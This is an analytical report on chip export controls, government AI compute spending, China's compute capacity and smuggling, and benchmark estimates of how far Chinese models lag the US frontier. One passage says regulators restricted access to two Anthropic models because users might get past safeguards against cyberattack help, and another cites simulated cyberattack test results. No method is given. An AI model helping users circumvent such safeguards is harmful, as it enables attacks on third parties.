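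The department now gives research money mainly to individual companies. It has awarded $150 million to xLight for a new EUV light source and $500 million to SandboxAQ, which uses AI to look for new chipmaking materials. In July 2026 it proposed another $874 million for seven companies. *US Chips Policy Gains In Intelligence* (Cytera, 2026) lists up to $300 million for GlobalFoundries to move data between chips with light, $245 million for Kepler's AI memory and $140 million for Multibeam's machines for stacking chips. In October the government announced final awards of up to $389 million for four companies working on chips that control electric power, according to *US to provide up to $389 million in CHIPS awards* (Evertiq, 2026).

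Cytera welcomes the new approach because it funds work on bottlenecks in AI computing instead of trying to copy Taiwan's factories. But these awards don't replace the shared laboratories. GAO found that Commerce had no detailed plan for the national research centre that the law requires, and estimated that Commerce had lost at least two years of planning by changing course.

General research budgets have been unstable too. The "Science" part of the Act authorised $81 billion for the National Science Foundation (NSF) over five years. An authorisation only sets a ceiling, and Congress has provided far less. For fiscal year 2026, the White House proposed cutting the NSF's budget by 57%, to $3.9 billion, while holding AI research roughly level. Congress instead gave the agency $8.75 billion, about 3% less than the year before.

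Governments also give researchers time on computers. A university team with no product to sell can't outbid a company for AI chips, and Chan describes existing federal help as fragmented. In January 2024 the NSF began piloting the National AI Research Resource. Agencies and companies contribute computing time, data and models, which researchers apply to use. A federal task force had recommended $2.6 billion over six years for the full version. In 2025 the NSF offered a smaller sum, up to $35 million, for a centre to run the resource.

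In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, ordering the Energy Department to connect the supercomputers and scientific data of its 17 national laboratories and use them to train AI models for research. His order provided no new money, but the following month the department announced more than $320 million for related projects.

### Guaranteed buyers, power and permits

A young chip company may have a good design but no certain customer. In November 2025, Britain offered to be the first customer for AI chips from British start-ups, and to spend up to £100 million if the chips are good enough. If none are, the government spends almost nothing. The Pentagon has agreed to buy the output of a rare earth mine in California for ten years and has bought a large stake in the mine's owner, according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025).

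China has guaranteed demand for domestic technology by mandate. In *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Allen told a US Senate subcommittee that the Communist Party had instructed all government agencies and many state companies to stop using foreign technology within three years. Huawei was preparing to meet that demand when American controls cut it off from TSMC in 2020.

Subsidies also do little for a data centre that is waiting for electricity. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips needs roughly 130 to 180 megawatts, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). Chan cites a forecast that American data centres will use 426 terawatt-hours in 2030, about 9% of the country's electricity and more than double their use in 2024. He wants faster permits, more staff to process grid connection requests, and action on electrical transformer shortages. China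 added over 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, has no budget of its own and concentrates on such obstacles. It proposes shorter environmental reviews for data centres, federal land to build them on and a larger power grid. It also proposes selling packages of American chips, models and software to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance", while enforcing chip controls against rivals more strictly.

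Federal officials can speed up only part of the permitting process, because state and local governments make many decisions about where a data centre can go. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a survey in which opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points in four months. Quicker permits cost the Treasury little, but they may leave residents with noise, higher power bills or a landscape they didn't want.

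### China's funds, vouchers and cheap power

The Chinese government supports its chip industry largely by buying shares in companies. The China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, often called the Big Fund, raised 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. Much of the money came from the finance ministry, state banks and state companies. The fund invests in chip factories and the companies that supply their machines and materials.

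Gelsinger puts the third round of the Chinese fund at about $47.5 billion and notes that this exceeds the $39 billion for American factories. The comparison is loose because the fund's managers can later sell their shares, whereas Washington gives most of its money away as grants. His American figure also leaves out the tax credit, while his Chinese figure leaves out the first two rounds and all provincial and city spending.

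The Chinese government's AI Plus initiative aims to spread AI through the economy. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, set targets of over 70% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Chan also describes a new $138 billion national venture fund whose main targets include robotics. It is a "guidance fund", which uses public money to attract private investors, so not all of the $138 billion is public spending.

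Several cities give start-ups computing vouchers that cover part of the cost of renting time at an approved data centre. Shanghai announced 600 million yuan of these vouchers in July 2025. They help small companies that can't afford their own chips, as well as data centres with idle machines, of which China had many in 2025, according to Phenomenal World. However, vouchers don't increase the total number of chips in the country.

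In 2025 Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia cut electricity bills by up to half for data centres that used Chinese chips. Huawei's systems use more power than comparable American ones for the same work, so companies that switch to them pay more to run their models. The subsidies covered part of this extra cost, which resulted from American export controls and Beijing's pressure to buy Chinese chips.

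### The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea

The Dutch and Japanese governments both restrict exports of chipmaking machines and spend public money on the industry that makes them. The Netherlands announced €2.5 billion in 2024 for housing, transport and technical training around Eindhoven, where ASML has its headquarters. ASML could pay for its own research, but it worried about finding enough workers and housing for them. Japan plans to spend at least 10 trillion yen (roughly $65 billion) on chips and AI by fiscal year 2030. Much of it is for Rapidus, a new company that aims to make some of the world's most advanced processors in Hokkaido.

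Subsidies in other countries make this double policy easier to afford. ASML's finance chief told investors in 2024 that the company bases its sales forecasts on world demand for chips, wherever the factories are. Allen argues that advanced machines China could not buy went instead to the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and Europe. When the US government subsidizes a factory in Arizona, it helps create a customer for the Dutch and Japanese companies that have lost sales of advanced machines in China. Those lost sales would hurt the companies more if governments stopped paying for new factories.

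South Korea could withhold high-bandwidth memory from China, but Samsung and SK Hynix, which make it, have large factories there, and Beijing could retaliate against them. The South Korean government has focused on building at home instead. Its 2026 budget proposal tripled AI spending to 10.1 trillion won, about $7 billion.

The government also supports several groups of companies in building Korean models. One of these groups, led by SK Telecom, trained a model with 519 billion parameters from scratch and released it for anyone to use, according to CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*. SK Telecom bought the chips itself and used at most 1,536 H200s, a small fraction of an American frontier cluster, for about 73 days.

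### Europe, Britain, India and the Gulf

Most governments have no chip technology to withhold, so of the two policies, they can only choose building at home. CNAS, a Washington think tank, counts 185 "sovereign AI" projects, meaning government-backed efforts to build computing centres, models or datasets for national purposes. The United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the money disclosed. These totals combine announcements, signed contracts and money already spent, so they are a better measure of ambition than of capacity. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that advanced models and large-scale computing are still concentrated in a few countries.

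The European Union has two programmes, AI factories and AI gigafactories. AI factories give researchers and start-ups expert help and time on public supercomputers. The EU had chosen 19 sites by late 2025, and Spain's health-focused one has a budget of $97 million. AI gigafactories would be far larger, with about 100,000 chips each. The EU wants four or five under InvestAI, a plan to raise €200 billion from public and private sources. Five would have about 500,000 chips in total, fewer than the 550,000 that Woodward and Rogoyski report at a single American site, Colossus 2. European operators would still import the chips and pay about twice the American price for electricity.

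Britain plans to expand its public AI computing twentyfold by 2030. Its Isambard-AI machine in Bristol cost £225 million and has about 5,400 Nvidia chips, a size better suited to university research than to frontier training. India's government pays private data centres to rent chips to researchers and start-ups at a discount, and mostly avoids building its own machines. The five-year programme began in 2024 with about $1.25 billion. This approach lets the government start quickly, but it has no machines of its own to use if the owners find better customers.

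The UAE has far more money than any of these governments planned to spend, and has reportedly put $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024. But it still needs US permission to get chips, and it accepted export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China to get them for a planned five-gigawatt campus. Nvidia supplies 45% of the computing projects that CNAS tracks.

### Models that Washington can switch off

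Until 2026, governments that worried about depending on the United States were mostly concerned about chips. Some allies, for example, objected to the import caps in the AI Diffusion rule. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its two most capable models, Mythos and Fable. The department was concerned that users could get round the safeguards that stopped the models from helping with cyberattacks. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that this was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model rather than the chips behind it.

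Anthropic couldn't quickly tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched off both models for everyone, including companies that used them through other firms' cloud services. On 26 June the department exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos, the more specialised model. International access to Fable returned on 1 July with tighter safeguards, less than three weeks after the first letter.

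The short interruption gave supporters of national AI programmes an example to point to. France's president warned that European governments couldn't build on models that might be switched off overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the episode to Europe's reliance on GPS. The United States used to degrade the civilian signal and could still deny it in a crisis, so Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington.

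Other writers expect customers to choose Chinese models. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* calls this likely, and CEPA, another Washington think tank, wrote that European and Asian customers were already looking for alternatives. The available figures, from CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), stop in June 2026, so they can't confirm this, but they show that the search had begun earlier. According to CNAS, the number of national models trained from scratch has roughly doubled every year, partly because governments fear losing access to foreign ones. Chinese models were almost absent from national projects before 2025 and now appear in six countries' projects, though American models remain the most common starting point.

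A country that builds a national data centre full of Nvidia chips still depends on the United States. CNAS argues that it has only swapped reliance on American cloud services for reliance on American hardware. That understates how much more slowly a hardware cutoff would take effect. Washington can cut off a hosted model in a day, but a country that already has the chips and has downloaded an open model can keep using both for years.

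Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that smaller countries pay for this kind of fallback, which would cost tens of millions to a few hundred million dollars. A single cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3–5 billion, not counting the cost of training a model on it. The cheaper option means using less capable models. In a joint British and American test in July 2026, Kimi K3, a leading Chinese open model, completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step simulated cyberattack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Weaker models are good enough for many other jobs. Switzerland's Apertus is well behind the best models, but the canton of Ticino adapted it to translate confidential documents and got better results than with one of Meta's models.

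### Public budgets beside private spending

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $650 billion in 2026, or about $1.8 billion a day. At that rate, they would take 22 days to match the $39 billion for American chip factories and a day and a half to match the $2.6 billion once proposed for the National AI Research Resource. Allen makes a similar comparison with the Apollo programme, which cost about $326 billion in today's money over 13 years. He put the AI spending of five American companies at more than $450 billion for 2026.

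| Who is spending | On what | Amount | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Public, or partly public** | | | | |
| US government | Chip factories | $39 billion | 2022–2026 | GAO |
| US government | Chip research | $11 billion, of which $0.5 billion spent | 2022 to mid-2026 | GAO |
| Chinese state investors | Third chip fund | $47.5 billion | Founded 2024 | 박 |
| Chinese state and private investors | Venture guidance fund | $138 billion | As of April 2026 | Chan |
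| EU public and private investors | InvestAI | €200 billion (target) | As of mid-2026 | Woodward and Rogoyski |
| UAE | AI at home and abroad | $148 billion (reported) | Early 2024 to mid-2026 | Woodward and Rogoyski |
| **Private** | | | | |
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft | Capital spending | $320 billion | 2025 | Phenomenal World |
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft | Capital spending | $650 billion (planned) | 2026 | Chan |
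| Investors in US AI | Private AI investment | $285.9 billion | 2025 | Woodward and Rogoyski |
| Alibaba | AI | $53 billion (planned) | Three years | Chan |

These sums are not directly comparable. The EU's target includes private money, the Chinese funds buy assets that they may later sell, and some of the private totals may overlap. But correcting for these differences would still leave American public spending far below the private total.

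A government that buys chips may add nothing to the world's supply. CNAS says that chip production has become a binding constraint on the growth of AI computing in 2026. While that lasts, a public data centre mostly gets chips that another buyer would have had. This can still be worthwhile if the chips go to a university laboratory or a hospital that could never outbid Microsoft. Governments can increase the supply by funding memory, packaging or the machines that make them, but this takes several years.

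Public money can also change where companies build. Shareholders may be better served by a factory in Taiwan than by one in Arizona. A government that fears a blockade of Taiwan has a reason to pay the difference, which no company would pay on the country's behalf. Cytera also argues for funding small firms with unproven technology, where a modest grant can reduce the risk enough to bring in private investors. The $874 million of proposed awards he discusses is less than half of what the four big companies spend on an average day, but little of those companies' money goes to start-ups developing new ways to stack chips.

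Public funds matter more where private capital is scarcer. Phenomenal World put China's expected AI spending for 2025 at $98 billion, under a third of what the four American companies spent that year. Alibaba's three-year plan is only slightly larger than the third chip fund. A Chinese toolmaker that loses the state's support would therefore have fewer other sources of funding than an American one.

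## Have the controls reduced the computing power China can use?

Chinese companies have far more AI compute than they did in 2022, but a smaller share of the world total. Emberson found in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, a country whose share halved in a year would still end the year with 65% more compute. The controls are therefore better judged by comparing Chinese companies' compute with what they would have had if they could have kept buying the best chips, since growth alone doesn't show that the controls failed.

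### Four sources of compute

Even the actual amount is hard to estimate, because smugglers don't report their sales and cloud companies don't disclose who rents their chips. The most detailed breakdown is ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which converts every type of chip into H100-equivalents. The last column compares the running total with the 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates the leading chip designers have sold worldwide.

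| Source | Best estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Running total | Share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 460,000 | 2% |
| Chips from Chinese designers | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | 1.36 million | 7% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1.35 million | 1.82 million | 9% |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million | 2.84 million | 14% |

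The figure for legal purchases is the most reliable, because Nvidia and AMD are public companies that report their sales. It does not include the H200. Nvidia's later revenue from China suggests that it sold about 80,000 H200s there, which would raise the legal total by roughly a sixth.

Huawei supplied 701,000 of the 904,000 H100-equivalents from Chinese designers. Most of the rest came from T-Head (Alibaba's chip unit), Cambricon, Hygon and Baidu's Kunlunxin. These figures are based on rated performance, which can be higher than performance in use. Huawei's Ascend 910C is rated at about 76% of an H100, but DeepSeek's researchers got about 60% of an H100's performance from it, according to McGuire in *China's AI Chip Deficit* (Council on Foreign Relations).

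ChinaTalk also made a separate estimate based on how much compute Chinese companies would need to train and serve the models they offer. This gave nearly the same total, 2.8 million. The agreement is encouraging, but ChinaTalk trusts the number only to within a factor of ten.

A Chinese government speech, which a reader pointed out to ChinaTalk, put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is a million billion operations a second). If that figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk counts inside China. If it refers to 8-bit arithmetic, it equals only half as many.

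### Why the published shares run from 5% to 14%

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts China's share of global AI compute at just over 5% at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk puts it at "about an eighth", though 2.8 million out of 20 million is closer to a seventh. The two estimates are close for the chips that both include.

Epoch AI's 5% estimate covers Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that customers in mainland China bought openly. ChinaTalk's figures for the same chips add up to 1.16 million H100-equivalents, or 5.8% of the world total. Including chips from smaller Chinese designers raises the share to about 7%, smuggled chips raise it to 9%, and rented chips raise it to 14%. Over a third of ChinaTalk's total is therefore computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

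Epoch AI has since published two more figures, both in its *Geopolitics of AI*. In April 2026 it estimated that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's compute, which is true only if rented chips are left out of the total. In October it used customs records and domestic production to estimate that about 10% of the AI compute added since 2022 had ended up in China, compared with 72% in the United States. Replacing ChinaTalk's smuggling figure with Epoch AI's higher one also gives 10% for the chips inside China.

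The share of chips that China owns is the better measure for a crisis, since Washington could cut off a rented chip in Singapore but not a chip in Shanghai. Rented chips also count when estimating what models Chinese companies can build this year. Either total is modest compared with the largest American holdings. Google alone owns about 5 million H100-equivalents, while all the chips inside China are roughly equal to the 1.7 million that OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

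The answer also depends on how computing power is measured. H100-equivalents measure arithmetic speed, so the 1.5 million H20s that Chinese companies bought count as only 224,000. Measured by memory bandwidth, the H20's strength, they equal about 1.8 million H100s. China is much less short of computing power for running AI models than for training them.

### Huawei's output

American officials told Congress in June 2025 that China would make only 200,000 AI chips that year. Epoch AI later estimated that Huawei alone produced 800,000 in 2025 and would produce 1.5 million in 2026. In December 2025, McGuire had used 800,000 as a deliberately high assumption.

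| Estimate | Huawei chips, 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | Compute as a share of Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire, median case | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million | Under 3%, falling to 1% by 2027 |
| McGuire, aggressive case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million | 5% in 2025, 4% in 2026, 2% in 2027 |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million | – | Under 4% in 2026 |

So McGuire's median count was probably half the true number, but his conclusion about Nvidia still holds. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips in 2026, about four times as many as Huawei, and each Nvidia chip is much more powerful. Measured in H100-equivalents, Nvidia's expected output is 23 million and Huawei's is 880,000.

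Many of Huawei's chips also contain foreign parts. According to McGuire, TSMC made nearly 3 million processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic) for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, although US rules barred it from doing so. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) reports that the orders came through other companies and that TSMC maintains it followed the rules. Each 910C uses two dies, and analysts who took a 910C apart found TSMC processors and Korean memory.

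Processors made in China cost more because a smaller share of them work. Blablová and Rahman reported in 2025 that yields at SMIC, Huawei's main manufacturer in China, were below 50%, against about 90% at TSMC for the same generation. The chance that a die has no defects falls exponentially as its area grows. If half of the 910C's 665-square-millimetre dies worked, about two-thirds of 400-square-millimetre dies from the same process would. This is probably why Huawei cut the dies in its new Ascend 950 to about 400 square millimetres. It gave up performance in return, and the 950 does about half as much arithmetic as an H100.

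Analysts disagree about whether processors or memory hold Huawei back more. McGuire takes the weaker new chip as a sign that SMIC is struggling, and suspects that TSMC made nearly all the earlier dies. But according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, SMIC's advanced factories could turn out tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if they made nothing else. Epoch AI's account of the 2026 chips favours memory as the main limit:

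- 750,000 use a slower kind of memory, similar to that in phones and laptops.
- 430,000 use high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that Huawei stockpiled from Samsung or obtained through smuggling in 2025.
- 240,000 use HBM made in China.
- 80,000 use newly smuggled HBM.

If processors were the bottleneck, Huawei would have little reason to build half its chips around inferior memory.

Chinese companies bought more than 10 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before the United States restricted it in December 2024. Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026, so the restriction, which had little visible effect on output in 2025, is only now starting to limit production. Huawei could make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 using only Chinese HBM, or 1% of Nvidia's expected output. If it also smuggled in ten times as much HBM as it could get in China, that share would rise to 11%.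 Even on optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory factories, Epoch AI projects 12–18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, less than Nvidia's output this year.

### The Horinger data centre

Estimates of a country's total computing power rest on sales figures and guesswork, but large data centres can be observed in satellite images. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used such images to study one of China's largest, in Inner Mongolia. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the size and number of cooling units on a roof show roughly how much computing equipment a building can hold. Cottier and Bye found four buildings with enough cooling for AI chips. Blurred fan blades and water vapour indicated that three were running.

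They then worked out which chips Huawei was selling about four months before each building opened. This gave an estimate of 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs in operation, or 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. Cottier and Bye put this at 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. Colossus 2 has kept growing, and Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put it at 1.475 million H100-equivalents on 27 November. That lowers the ratio to 5.5%, with a range of 2% to 10% given the uncertainty about Horinger.

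The gap in computing power is wider between the two countries' largest sites than between the countries as a whole. The United States has about seven times as much compute as China, but Colossus 2, the largest American site, has 18 times as much as Horinger. Two other Chinese sites may match or slightly exceed Horinger, but none that Cottier and Bye examined comes near Colossus 2. Only about a ninth of the 910Cs sold went to Horinger, so most of the rest are scattered among other buyers and sites, which makes them harder to combine for training a large model.

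Harithas argued that China could probably still assemble a cluster of 100,000 chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* supports this, projecting that the fourth building will bring the Horinger site to 104,000 H100-equivalents in December. But the leading clusters are now much larger, and Epoch AI projects only 141,000 H100-equivalents at Horinger in early 2028. Horinger also probably serves a variety of customers rather than a single laboratory, and several companies, including Anthropic, share Colossus 2.

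### Smuggled chips

Export controls apply to the sale of a chip, but chips are small enough to carry in a suitcase and keep working for years after they are sold. Diversion usually starts with a lawful purchase in a country where buyers face fewer restrictions. The buyer, or someone the buyer sells to, then sends the chips to China with paperwork that names a different final user. The manufacturer knows its direct customer but may not know who that customer is buying for, and BIS has few staff abroad to check that servers are still where they should be.

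Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. ChinaTalk's median is 452,000. For 2025, ChinaTalk ran a Monte Carlo simulation that drew repeatedly from a range of plausible values for each unknown quantity. Its estimate for that year depends heavily on which smuggling cases have come to light. News of an alleged plot by executives of the server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China raised it from 240,000 to 312,000 overnight.

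Trade statistics offer independent evidence of smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though it is not proof, because customs offices can record the same shipment differently for innocent reasons. If the gap did consist of AI chips, it would represent very roughly 100,000 to 200,000 H100-equivalents, depending on the model. Most of the chips in Epoch AI's median estimate would then have travelled by other routes.

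A smuggled chip is probably worth less than a legal one. Nvidia won't repair it, and a buyer who collects small batches from several middlemen will find it harder to build a large, uniform cluster. Nobody has good data on how many of these chips work together in big training runs.

### Rented chips

Until the November 2026 rule, Chinese companies could lawfully train models on Nvidia's newest chips in other companies' data centers. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) describes ByteDance and Alibaba doing this on a large scale in Malaysia and nearby countries. Stanciuc's *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (2026) reports that BIS began mapping such arrangements in August 2026, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 drew attention to them.

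ChinaTalk's least certain estimate is for rented computing power, at about a million H100-equivalents. The largest unknown is a cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia. ChinaTalk also used a multiplier to guess at arrangements that nobody has reported.

ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use these chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data so far. That reasoning is weak. During training, the chips mainly exchange data with one another inside the data centre, and it matters little if progress reports reach a developer in Beijing a fraction of a second late. A ChinaTalk reader suggested a likelier obstacle, that Chinese law restricts sending users' data abroad. That would limit some training and some services for Chinese users, but a company could still train on public text.

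Rented chips are the largest of the four sources, so the November rule could reduce China's usable compute more than any seizure of smuggled servers. Its effect won't be visible until after February 2027, when the grace period for existing data centres ends.

### The Megaspeed investigation

Investigators find it hard to tell diversion from rental, as in the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented out computing power and was one of Nvidia's biggest customers. The rules then allowed Chinese customers to rent its chips over the internet, but moving the servers themselves to China without a licence would have been illegal. The original sale could look the same to Nvidia in either case.

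American officials opened an inquiry into Megaspeed in 2024. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) reports what the Commerce and Justice departments later disclosed. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. The following month Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no-sell" list, and American and Singaporean officials inspected a site and interviewed Alice Huang, Megaspeed's chief executive at the time.

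BIS did not add Megaspeed to the Entity List until 23 November 2026, when it also listed six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* cites press reports that Commerce had paused its inquiry after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS, and that the listing stalled for months.

Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that the rule listing the companies cites a "significant risk" that they are or will become involved in diversion, but does not say that any took place. BIS can act on such a risk without the proof of an offence that a criminal conviction requires, so the listing does not establish that Megaspeed diverted any chips.

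The Justice Department is now leading a criminal investigation, and on 8 December it unsealed an indictment of Shuwei Shao, the head of a Chinese electronics company, for allegedly conspiring to divert servers with Nvidia chips to China. Prosecutors allege that he acted on Megaspeed's behalf, according to *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (Scripps News, 2026). *Chinese missile parts supplier, Megaspeed linked in $2.5B Nvidia server smuggling case* (Viviani, 2026) reports that Shao's company makes components for Chinese missile and radar systems. No court has yet ruled on the charge, but if it is true, the case concerns military suppliers as well as commercial laboratories.

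Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal*. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has testified to Congress that Nvidia broke no trade laws. ChinaTechNews.com's opinion article *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) asserts that $10 billion of restricted chips reached Chinese companies and the Chinese military. Officials have not published a comparable figure. Until they do, the case is better evidence of slow enforcement than of how much compute China has gained, because Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 and BIS took another 17 months to require everyone else to get a licence.

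### How much of the gap comes from the controls?

Before the controls, Nvidia had about 90% of China's AI chip market, according to Blablová and Rahman, and earned 20–25% of its revenue there, according to McGuire. If Chinese companies had kept buying 20–25% of Nvidia's chips without the controls, and if Nvidia supplied two-thirds of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents, they would now own roughly 2.7–3.3 million H100-equivalents of Nvidia hardware. By ChinaTalk's count, they own about 0.9 million H100-equivalents of foreign chips, including smuggled ones, and rent another million.

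On these assumptions, the controls have cut the foreign compute that Chinese companies own by about two-thirds. Renting has made up about half the loss, so the foreign compute these companies can use is only 30–40% lower than it would have been without the controls. This probably overstates the effect, because American spending on chips rose sharply after 2022 and China's share of Nvidia's sales would have fallen anyway. Chinese companies would also have bought fewer Huawei chips if they could have bought Nvidia's.

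American cloud companies invest about seven times as much in AI data centres as Chinese ones, by McGuire's figures, and the United States has about seven times as much AI compute, so a sceptic could even attribute the whole gap to money. Chan blames both the controls and limited capital for the shortage at Chinese laboratories, particularly start-ups. McGuire thinks Chinese companies spend little mainly because they can't get the chips to fill new data centres.

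The evidence on demand partly supports McGuire. In six months, companies sought US licences to export 3.4 million chips to China. At $30,000 each, those would cost about $100 billion, nearly twice what Alibaba plans to spend on AI in three years. Exporters may have asked for more than their customers would buy, but Chinese companies have also smuggled chips and rented them overseas. Huawei postponed selling its AI chips abroad because it couldn't meet demand at home, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026). Weak demand therefore explains little of the gap. Limited capital explains more, especially for start-ups, but nobody knows how much Chinese companies would have invested with free access to chips.

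The controls would reduce China's computing power even if Chinese budgets were fixed, because they push buyers towards chips that are worse value. At the prices Epoch AI assumes, $20,000 for Huawei's best new chip and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300, the B300 does 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar. The two chips offer the same memory bandwidth per dollar, so Huawei's is worse value mainly for training.

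Much of Huawei's weakness as a producer comes from its technical lag behind Nvidia. The controls keep SMIC from using the best lithography machines to make Huawei's chips, so Nvidia's coming Rubin chips will have about twice the transistor density of Huawei's. But Nvidia also has better chip designs, and software that it began developing 12 years before Huawei began its own. Huawei would trail Nvidia even without the controls, but that would have hurt Chinese AI developers little because they could have bought Nvidia's chips. In 2024, when Nvidia could sell only weakened chips in China, Chinese companies still bought about a million of them, compared with 200,000 of Huawei's 910Bs.

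Beijing has caused some of the present shortage by discouraging purchases of the H20 and rationing the H200. McGuire argued in December 2025 that the Chinese government was almost certainly refusing the H20 to win approval for better chips. Washington approved a much better chip that month, but Beijing kept limiting imports through 2026. It seems to want customers for Huawei more than McGuire thought, even if that means less computing power now.

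The controls' future effect on China's compute depends largely on enforcement. Rhodium Group, a research firm that studies China's economy, modelled what would happen if Washington stopped smuggling, policed remote access and withdrew the H200 licences. In 2027, compute in the United States would be 12 times what Chinese companies could use, compared with 6 times under looser enforcement. By 2030 the ratio could reach 17 if Chinese chip production grows slowly, or fall to 5 if it grows fast.

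## Have the controls held back Chinese AI models?

According to Epoch AI, every model at the AI frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. On broad tests, the best Chinese models usually match American ones that are four to eight months old, which is a short delay for a country with about a seventh of America's AI compute. The controls have probably lengthened the delay, but evaluators disagree about how long it is, and nobody can observe what Chinese developers would have built with free access to Nvidia's chips.

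### Measuring the lag

The most detailed official estimate concerns DeepSeek V4 Pro, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in April 2026. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put it about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI treats AI models like students sitting an exam. Each model has a capability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The probability that the model solves the task is:

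p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimated each model's capability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fitted the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) in hacking, software, science, maths and abstract reasoning. A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time, and a lead of 400 points over another model means ten times the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds. To express the gap as time, CAISI looked for an older American model at V4 Pro's level and found GPT-5, from August 2025.

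Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines benchmarks in a similar way. DeepSeek estimated its own lag at three to six months, but the scores it published would put V4 Pro level with American models two months old.

Chinese developers have released stronger models since then. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) matched GLM-5.2, released in June, to an American model from the previous December. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), covers only hacking. It found that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

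Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, released Kimi K3 in July and K3.1 Pro in October. The blogger scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) estimates K3's lag behind the US frontier using two indexes, which give very different results. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares K3.1 Pro with a model Anthropic released four months earlier.

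| Evaluator | Chinese model | Tests | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best at each date, 2023–2025 | ECI | 7 on average (4–14) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields, some tests private | 8 |
| DeepSeek's scores, as CAISI compares them | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Chosen by DeepSeek | 2 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Four fields, one test private | 6 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4–7 |
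| scaling01 | Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2–1.6 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 | ECI, preliminary | 4.4–5.3 |
| UK AISI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Three simulated networks | 4 |

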